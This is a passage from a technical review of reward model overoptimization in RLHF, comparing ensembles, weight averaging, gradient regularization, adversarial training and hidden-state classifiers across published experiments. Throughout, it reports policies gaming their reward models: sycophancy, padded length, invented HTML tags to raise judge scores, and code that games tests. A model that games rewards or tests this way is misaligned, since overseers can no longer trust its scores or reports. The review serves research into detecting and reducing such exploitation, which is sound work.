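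These percentages compare the ends of the curves, so they combine the effects of a faster rise and a smaller fall. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe within their range of n, so most of the 30% gain probably doesn't come from delaying it. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty beat those chosen by single reward models on 57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2% of prompts. Most of the benefit therefore came from using several reward models, and the rule for combining them mattered little.

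The rule mattered more under PPO. For noisy labels, the table shows how often the gold model scored the final answers higher than those obtained with single reward models.

| Proxy size | Optimization method | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

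A plausible reason is that PPO can make a rare answer common, so one member's isolated error does more damage than in best-of-n.

Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, kept gold reward near its peak even in runs of 10,000 steps, without noticeably reducing performance. Single reward models needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which lowered gold reward considerably. The ensemble therefore helped, because it made a much weaker penalty sufficient. But a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so gold reward may have stayed flat only because the policy stopped short of the point where it would have started to decline.

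Coste and colleagues also found that small differences in validation loss did not predict which reward models would lead to overoptimization. Among five single reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

### Different pretraining, different errors

Human annotators may consistently favor something like length, a bias that randomly flipping labels doesn't introduce. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For the third, summarizing news articles without contradicting them, they used a reward model trained to judge factual consistency.

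They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined which pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining to ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

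The 25 models had nearly the same held-out accuracy but often gave their highest scores to different answers. With 64 candidate summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models scored the same one highest 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to make the same errors. When one model was used to select the best of 64 summaries, scores from models with the same pretraining rose 89% as much as its own, compared with 76% for models with different pretraining.

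The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averaged the scores of its five members. The value of n was 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task | Parameters per member | Single | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
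| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members were pretrained differently helped more in every row of the table. But a single larger model can be a better use of the same number of parameters. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion in total) did no better than one 3-billion-parameter reward model on summaries, though it did slightly better on dialogue.

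The reinforcement learning results come closer to showing a delay. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty weights, where a lower weight allows more optimization. The table shows the larger model's reward for dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles again use the mean.

| KL penalty weight | Single | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
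|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, the highest reward was at a weight of 0.1. With different pretraining, it was at 0.05 and was clearly higher, which is a delay in the full sense. The tested weights are too far apart to locate either peak precisely. The pattern was similar for the 770-million-parameter reward models for Reddit summaries. As the weight decreased from 0.03 to 0.01, reward fell with single models and with different fine-tuning, but it was still rising with different pretraining.

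This is some of the best evidence that a reward model's representation affects the turning point. Members with different pretraining had the same architecture, preference data and source of pretraining text, but their errors still differed enough to make the combined score harder to exploit. Some exploitable errors therefore seem to come from the pretrained representation and to vary by chance. The ensemble averages over this chance variation without improving any single representation.

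The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a judge instead, ensembles still did better than single reward models. But PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which answers got worse as KL divergence increased, and no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n on dialogue.

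Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the ensemble members' rewards usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well. More cautious rules were slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. This fits the idea that caution helps most when the members are noisy.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that ensembles failed to prevent, even when the members had different pretraining:

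- In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

For news summaries, ensembles helped little, and pretraining their members differently brought almost no further benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led policies to write very short summaries, because these contain few claims that could contradict the article.

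The usual argument for penalizing disagreement depends on ensemble members disagreeing about unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If every member has learned that somewhat longer summaries are better, all of them may give very long summaries high scores, so the variance can stay low where the penalty is most needed.

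### Sharing one backbone

Running five large reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. A cheaper ensemble keeps one backbone, the network that produces the hidden state h, and gives each member its own reward head:

rᵢ = wᵢ · h

When linear heads share a representation h, the mean of their scores is w̄ · h, where w̄ is the average of their weights. A single head with weights w̄ would give the same score. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance can still help, because both use the disagreement between heads. Training changes the heads little along directions in which the training answers hardly vary, so the heads keep different random weights there and disagree about answers that differ along those directions. But they can't disagree about a difference that h does not encode.

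*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested three reward heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter OPT backbone. The lowest of the three scores served as the reward, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward. Training against the heads with PPO led to a gold reward similar to that from three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The separate models also started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment suggests that sharing the backbone loses little when the members already share pretraining. It doesn't show how the heads would compare with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

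Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variation between ensemble members. They keep each large weight matrix fixed and add the product of two much thinner matrices, which are trained. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble in which each member has its own adapter and head, so members can have different hidden states. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison found adapter ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

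However, separate adapters don't guarantee diversity. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters and found that their disagreement rose quickly as a policy moved from 0 to 50 nats. After that, disagreement barely differed between good answers and overoptimized ones. They then added a training term that pushes the adapters apart by rewarding a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of their stacked A matrices. This norm is higher when the matrices span more independent directions. With this term, disagreement rose more gradually throughout training.

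Policies still overoptimized when they maximized the mean score of these more diverse ensembles. On summaries, penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores eliminated the decline in gold reward over the tested range. The policy then reached a higher gold reward at a lower KL divergence than one trained with a conventional reward model. Diversity therefore helped mainly by making the penalty informative. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unusual answers.

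### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint to make the models differ. They then averaged the models' weights into a single reward model, which takes no more computation to run than one of the originals.

Averaging the weights of several reward models only works if corresponding weights play similar roles in each network. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model usually ensures this, but averaging networks trained separately from scratch generally fails. Weight averaging therefore can't combine reward models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

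Ramé and colleagues give a simplified argument for why averaging weights could beat averaging scores. Suppose a fine-tuning run learns to use feature j with probability pⱼ. With many members, the feature's influence on the reward is proportional to pⱼ when averaging scores but to pⱼ² when averaging weights, because weight averaging multiplies both the hidden feature and the reward head's weight on it by pⱼ. A feature learned in 90% of runs counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20% of runs, compared with 4.5 times when averaging scores. Weight averaging therefore suppresses features that only some runs learn, such as those that memorize mislabeled pairs, but a flaw that every run learns keeps its full influence.

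Ramé and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, and scored them with a larger reward model as a control. The control score rose and then collapsed during training. Averaging the weights of more reward models produced higher control scores and a later collapse. An AI judge preferred the policy trained with six averaged models to the policy trained with the best single one 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. The experiments tested score averaging with only two models, so they don't show whether averaging weights would beat averaging the scores of six models.

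### Tests from 2026

Afrin and Shihab recently tested an ensemble of five evaluators from three model families. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems and used 120 of the problems for the final comparison. Selecting answers by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of these problems. Using the minimum score and penalizing disagreement each gave 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

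An ensemble of five evaluators picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble also clearly reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates, but even the ensemble usually failed to pick a correct one. The language model rarely solved these problems, and 32 candidates are too few to look for the point where adding more starts to lower accuracy.

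Other recent work is also small-scale. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes an ensemble among its baselines, but its language experiments use 70-million-parameter reward models. Pretraining a current large model again just to change its seed would be extremely expensive. Combining reward models from several developers is a more practical way to get different representations, but the estimate of 1.5 effective members out of four suggests that these models would still share many errors.

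## Do the published curves show better representations or something else?

Several of the methods described so far produced gold reward curves that decline later than the baseline's, or never decline within the tested range. A better representation could explain this, but so could smaller scores, a gold model that shares the proxy's mistakes, an experiment that stopped too early, or a lucky training run.

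### Smaller scores can look like a later decline

Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). If a training loss halves every score, the exponential becomes

exp((r/2)/λ) = exp(r/(2λ))

Halving the scores gives the same policy as keeping the original scores and doubling the penalty. The ranking of answers doesn't change, so the reward model has the same accuracy and makes the same mistakes. With λ = 0.1, halving the scores cuts the undeserved advantage of an answer overrated by half a point from a factor of about 150 to 12. But an answer that deserves a 1-point lead also loses most of its advantage, which falls from a factor of 22,000 to about 150.

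The same problem affects curves plotted against training steps, even without a penalty. In plain gradient ascent with small steps, halving the rewards makes the policy follow the same path at half the speed, so a peak at step 300 moves to step 600. Some training methods cancel this effect. The usual form of GRPO divides rewards by their spread, and the Adam optimizer rescales updates based on the size of recent gradients. The effect of reward scale therefore varies between experiments.

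This objection applies more strongly to BSR, the penalty on average scores, than to GRM, because Hong and colleagues used a KL penalty in their policy runs and Yang and colleagues did not. The GRM reward curves are all shifted to start at zero, but that doesn't equalize the spread of the scores.

Plotting gold reward against KL divergence removes the effect of a uniform change in scale, because the original and rescaled reward models lead to the same set of ideal policies. It doesn't remove the effect of a loss that compresses only the highest scores. Best-of-n avoids both problems because it weights answers by a power of their reward quantile, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. If U is the share of the policy's answers that score lower, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n · Uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as probable, whatever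 its score.

For reinforcement learning, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes putting the rewards from each reward model on a common scale. The researchers ran the starting policy on all the training prompts and used the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores to rescale the rewards. They also trained with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.02. Doubling the penalty is equivalent to halving the scores, so comparing two such runs indicates how much a difference in scale could matter.

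*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy without repairing the proxy. Smaller scores also limit the damage but leave the proxy flawed.

### Gold models with the same blind spots

Suppose proxy reward and gold reward each equal true quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1. Quality is independent of the errors, but the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A 1-point gain in proxy reward then brings, on average, 0.5 points of true quality and 0.75 points of gold reward. If a new training loss raises the correlation to 0.9, the gain in gold reward rises to 0.95 points while the gain in quality stays at 0.5. The loss appears to help only because it made the proxy's errors more like the gold model's.

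Mistakes shared by the proxy and gold models can also hide a turning point. The usual experimental design makes shared mistakes more likely, because the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels and learns the mistakes in them.

GRM's gold model and larger proxies all started from Mistral 7B, so a loss that preserves Mistral's features could bring a proxy closer to this particular gold model. This can't fully explain GRM's results, because GRM also helped proxies built on Gemma, and the resulting policies did better when GPT-4o was the judge. But GPT-4o compared only the final policies, so its judgments don't show when quality peaked. Eisenstein and colleagues found more cases of declining quality in their ensemble experiments when they changed the judge to PaLM 2.

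### Curves that stop too early

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula gives an idea of how far an experiment needs to go. If d* is the location of the peak, gold reward as a share of its peak value is

1 − (d/d* − 1)²

Gold reward falls 10% below its peak when d is 32% larger than d*, which means 73% more KL divergence. Observing this fall takes about 2,800 candidates per prompt if the peak is at 4 nats, and about 137,000 if it is at 6.25 nats.

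The GRM experiments stopped at n = 405 candidates per prompt. A flaw has to occur in at least 0.17% of the policy's answers to have an even chance of appearing among that many. GRM's rising curve is good evidence against common flaws, but it doesn't rule out flaws ten times rarer.

### The same reward model can give a different curve

Gold reward also depends on how the policy is trained. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left the reward unchanged and altered the policy's training objective to

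average reward − γ · ‖gradient of average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the new term. Their idea is that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. True quality should rarely jump like that, so a sharp peak probably reflects an error. Each update computes the gradient, moves the policy's weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to adjust the weights to reach a flatter region.

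The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text doesn't. The method also can't detect a flat region where the proxy is wrong. A steady preference for longer answers might be an example.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 policies. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a trained reward model provided the reward, and the figures are win rates against reference answers. For grade-school math, the reward came mainly from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model given the correct answer, and the figures are the share of correct final answers.

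| Policy training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | Math, 0.5 billion | Math, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

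Without regularization, the smaller math policy learned to raise its judge score by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The score rose sharply, while correctness peaked early. Gradient regularization prevented this without any change to the judge. The math results are stronger evidence than the AlpacaFarm results, because a fixed rule checked the math answers. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano both labeled the reward model's training data and judged the policies, so policies could score well by exploiting GPT-4.1-Nano's mistakes.

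Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy. Applying the ideal-policy formula k times gives π₀ · exp(k · r/λ), which is the ideal policy for a single run with penalty λ/k. Five rounds at a weight of 0.3 should therefore reach the same policy as one run at 0.06. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, proxy reward was similar by step 1,200, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets helped three of the four policies tested and made almost no difference to the fourth.

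So the same reward model can lead to quite different gold reward at similar proxy reward. Its accuracy on the policy's answers can also change during training. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell below its starting value because the policy had moved toward answers that the reward model could score more accurately, not because the reward model had improved.

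*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, from ICML 2026, changes the policy's representations, not the reward model's. Its method, prompt KL regularization, applies the KL penalty only to the policy's next-token predictions within the prompt and leaves the answer unconstrained. On three tasks, policies trained this way exploited the reward less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and were at least as accurate on the true task.

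Two further experiments support the idea that how the policy processes the prompt affects exploitation. Adjusting activations on the prompt gave a better trade-off between accuracy and exploitation than adjusting them on the answer. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer exploitation or reduce it. These results indicate that part of the problem lies in how the policy represents its task, and a better reward model may not fix that.

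### Chance and tuning

Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm policy, training a new starting policy and reward model each time. The win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a KL penalty, and 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% with gradient regularization. The best and worst runs with the KL penalty differ by 13 points, whereas the two methods differ by only 2.2 points on average. If each method had used a different starting policy and reward model, the experiment could easily have produced a large difference in either direction.

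Gradient regularization did better in all three repetitions, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Comparing the methods within each repetition, rather than ignoring the pairing, reduces the standard error from 5.6 points to about 0.5. But three pairs are very few, and if the methods were equally good, gradient regularization would do better in all three about one time in eight.

Differences between the curves can also come from tuning. For the two smaller AlpacaFarm policies, the researchers tried five KL penalty weights and three strengths of gradient regularization, so the comparison with the baseline was fair. For math, they reused both settings from the earlier experiments without tuning them. When a fixed rule checked the answers during training, the smaller policy was correct 44.2% of the time with the KL penalty and 52.1% with no regularization. The penalty was probably too strong for math, which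 may exaggerate the advantage of gradient regularization there.

Studies of reward models have the same problem, as with the much heavier penalty on InfoRM in the CausalRM experiments.

### Predicting which errors will grow

The formula for the ideal policy can also predict which of a reward model's errors optimization will amplify. Luo and colleagues, who trained a robot arm that increasingly opened the wrong drawer, apply the formula to whole types of outcome. If type c makes up a share p₀(c) of the starting policy's attempts, its share under the ideal policy is

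p(c) = p₀(c) · (average of exp(r/λ) within c) / (average of exp(r/λ) over all attempts)

When the penalty is strong, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so a type grows if its average score is above the overall average. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores dominate both averages. If an error accounts for most of the top scores, it can then displace successes and lower gold reward. The rise of an error alongside success and the classic decline in gold reward are two stages of the same process.

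In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The formula therefore predicts that both successes and wrong-drawer failures will become more common, and they did. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy because wrong-drawer failures were only about 17% of all failures. Even if the reward model had separated them perfectly from successes, its overall accuracy would have risen only from 85% to 93%.

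In a second, sharper test, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and the reward model gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, largely regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that stacks using the decoy would increase in only one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

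Another test used a simpler form of training in which the policy only chose among fixed options. Across the drawer settings, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the difference between those failures' average score and the overall average. It had a correlation of only 0.10 with the reward model's accuracy at ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures.

Gentler optimization only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Changing the images given to the reward model worked better. After each attempt, the researchers reset every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position, rendered the images again and had the same reward model score them. On the stacking task, this eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. This is another large improvement with no change to the reward model's representation.

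The evidence comes from robots, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the same condition for language models. Under weak optimization, sycophancy increases if the reward model scores agreeing with a user's false claim higher on average than correcting it. For best-of-n, the condition compares averages of a power of the reward quantile instead of averages of the reward.

### What kinds of evidence exist

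The table covers the main changes to reward models. An independent judge assesses quality but didn't label the proxy's training data. Matched accuracy means the reward models ranked test comparisons about equally well.

| Intervention | Best-of-n | Policy training | Independent judge | Visible turning point | Matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Up to n = 60,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, by test loss |
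| POLAR pretraining | No | Yes | Yes | No | Roughly |
| GRAM pretraining | Up to n = 244 | Yes | Yes | Baselines only | No |
| GRM | Up to n = 405 | Yes | Yes | Baselines; GRM only in a rerun | No |
| BSR | No | Yes | Yes | Baseline plateau only | In one test |
| InfoRM | No | Yes | Yes | Baseline; InfoRM only in a rerun | Only in a rerun |
| Goal-state contrastive loss | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
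| Crome | Up to n = 32 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ensembles, same pretraining | Up to n = 12,500 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ensembles, different pretraining | Up to n = 64 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Individual members only |

Ensembles of differently pretrained reward models come closest to having all five kinds of evidence, although their best-of-n test was short. The matched comparisons for single reward models are less encouraging, since BSR barely changed the policy's win rate and POLAR's larger gains are available only as final scores.

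### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use problems with checkable answers, so that no gold model is needed. Researchers would train standard reward models and models with the new objective, each on several amounts of data, then compare pairs, one of each kind, with equal accuracy on the starting policy's answers. Training several models of each kind matters because weakening only the better one to match the baseline could also change what it has learned.

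To isolate the representation, researchers would freeze each model's hidden states, train a new linear reward head on the same comparisons, and score the same pool of answers with every reward model. With 200 prompts and 137,000 answers to each, the pool would contain about 27 million answers, which is feasible with a small policy and short problems. If the curves coincide at equal accuracy, the new objective's representation adds no robustness in this test. If the curves start with the same slope but the new objective's curve peaks later and higher, its representation has reduced the errors that cause the decline.

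In the reinforcement learning part, researchers would transform each reward model's scores, without changing their order, so that all the models' scores have the same distribution on the starting policy's answers. They would run the same search over penalty weights for both kinds of reward model and repeat the whole process at least five times with paired seeds, both with and without gradient regularization. If the new objective's advantage disappears with gradient regularization, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, its main benefit was probably a smoother reward. Developers could also get that benefit by changing the policy's training.

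## Does updating the reward model against the policy do more than improving it beforehand?

Every reward model in that experiment would stay fixed while the policy changed. Some researchers see this as the main problem, because any fixed reward model has errors, and optimization makes the answers that the reward model overrates more common. On this view, developers need new information about the policy's current answers.

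Optimization can make a flaw common enough for people to notice and correct. In the earlier example, it raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 13%. Only about 2 in 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers pair a flawed answer with a sound one, compared with about 225 in 1,000 for the optimized policy.

A better starting representation could still help by reducing the computation each update needs. If the hidden state h already separates flawed answers from sound ones, an update only has to change the reward head's weights w. If both kinds of answer have the same h, no choice of w can give them different rewards, and developers have to retrain the whole network. A better representation can also limit the damage between updates, when the policy optimizes against a fixed reward model, by making that model more robust.

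### Repeated rounds of preference labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of preference training. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

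In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank by less each round, and the gains leveled off after the third. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every variant.

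The best variant trained each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, so its fourth proxy had four times as much data as its first. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy. This is good evidence that comparisons of a recent policy's answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting policy's answers. The experiment doesn't include a proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so it doesn't show whether four rounds of updates work better than collecting all 4,000 comparisons beforehand. The first-round proxy was also easy to beat, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

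Policies carried over from the previous round, instead of restarted, often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. In the simplest version, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Proxy reward models with 160 million parameters did better than smaller ones, especially in variants that carried reward models or policies over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger reward models produce safer intermediate policies, so improving a reward model beforehand can make later updates work better.

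Alternately updating the reward model and the policy may never reach a stable point, where retraining the reward model on the answers of a policy optimized against it leaves the reward model unchanged. Existing convergence proofs require, among other things, that small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's answers, a condition PPO generally violates. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which alternates between updating a reward model and a policy, reports that earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches.

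### Searching for errors in advance

Repeated rounds of updates correct the reward model's errors only after the policy runs into them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues train a separate policy to look for these errors. This search can also find flaws that are missing from any fixed list of exploits. The derivation of GRM's losses also involves an adversarial policy, but that policy is never trained.

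The adversary needs two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂. Its reward is

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

as long as r₁ scores the answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Other answers get a much lower reward. With λ around 10, the adversary learns to write answers that the target scores well and the second model scores very badly. The researchers add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each as the loser against an ordinary answer, and retrain the target from scratch. Nobody labels them. The method assumes that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it strongly enough.

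That assumption mostly held. The team attacked three leading reward models of 27 to 340 billion parameters, and in 79% to 100% of cases human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The correlation between gold reward and disagreement between two reward models was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the adversary's answers. Disagreement therefore seems better suited to finding bad answers than to penalizing every answer during policy training.

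Policies trained against the retrained reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward barely declined, though its peak was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, too little to explain the longer training. But the number of training steps is a poor measure of optimization pressure, and two rounds of adversarial training also tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

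Bukharin and colleagues also compared adversarial training with fixed alternatives in the same setup. When the gold model judged the answers, adversarial training did at least as well as reward model ensembles and RRM, which adds answers from other prompts to the training data. When other language models judged the answers, RRM was a strong competitor, but policy training was much more stable with adversarial training.

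After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. Other errors may have remained, because this was only one way of searching and it can't find errors that both reward models share. The ordinary policy runs are a better test of robustness to undiscovered errors, because those policies could exploit any error they came across. They lasted longer before overoptimizing, so some robustness extended beyond the answers in the training data. It probably doesn't extend to other reward models, since attacks on one transferred to another weakly or not at all. Adding many more than 1,000 of the adversary's answers made the final policy worse, perhaps because those answers were too similar to one another.

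### A classifier that reads the hidden states

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a classifier on its hidden states. A policy called the Hacker earns proxy reward plus a bonus for fooling the classifier, which learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. A new policy then trains on the reward

r(x, y) · A(h)^γ

where A is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on genuine answers and exploits with similarly high scores, A averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward, and one at the second keeps 4%. (The scores have to be positive, because shrinking a negative score would raise it.)

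The reward model had given the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The hidden state therefore already contained information that could separate them, but the reward head made little use of it, so the reward model didn't need a richer representation to detect exploits like these.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The first three methods listed below the starting policy use reward models that were not updated using a search for exploits.

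| Reward model | Sycophancy rate | Average summary length (tokens) | Code that games the tests | Code that passes held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Standard | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial training | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
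| Standard, with the classifier | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

InfoRM, which restricts the representation beforehand, controlled these exploits about as well as adversarial training did. Retraining on the Hacker's answers worked only slightly better. The classifier worked much better than any of these methods. With it, true performance kept improving or held steady where it had declined with the standard reward model.

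Beigi and colleagues credit the classifier's advantage to continuous checking during training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix. But they also freeze the classifier before the final policy starts training. Together, the reward model and classifier act as a fixed reward model, and the policy can still learn answers that fool both. The comparison supports searching for exploits in advance and using the results well, but it doesn't test updates during policy training.

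Classifiers trained on one kind of exploit only partly protected against others. A classifier trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. But the sycophancy classifier reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while a classifier trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. In the main experiments, a KL penalty alone reduced test gaming to 47.9% with Llama 2. Beigi and colleagues warn that their method may miss failures that come from the preference data.

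### Using the policy's own hidden states

R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model), by Huang and colleagues, does update the reward model throughout policy training. They noticed that the policy's hidden states differ between exploiting and normal answers. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. R2M gives the reward head access to these states:

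1. As the policy processes an answer, R2M saves its last-layer hidden state at every token.
2. A cross-attention layer compares the reward model's own hidden state h with the saved states and combines the most relevant ones into a new vector ĥ.
3. The reward head scores the mixture (1 − ω)ĥ + ωh. The weight ω starts near 1 and falls to a floor of 0.6 or 0.7, so the reward model's own representation always counts for more.
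4. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as chosen and rejected. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that favors clearer distinctions within each group of answers.

Only the cross-attention layer and reward head change. If both models have 8 billion parameters, these parts have about 34 million weights, or 0.4% of the reward model. The policy has to compute its hidden states anyway, and Huang and colleagues report that the added time and memory are negligible.

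The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, which started at 22.9%.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 28.4% |
| Fixed, with further preference training beforehand | 30.5% |
| Reward head updated, no policy hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M without the Bradley-Terry loss | 31.5% |
| R2M without the extra term | 32.3% |
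| R2M with random noise instead of policy hidden states | 25.4% |
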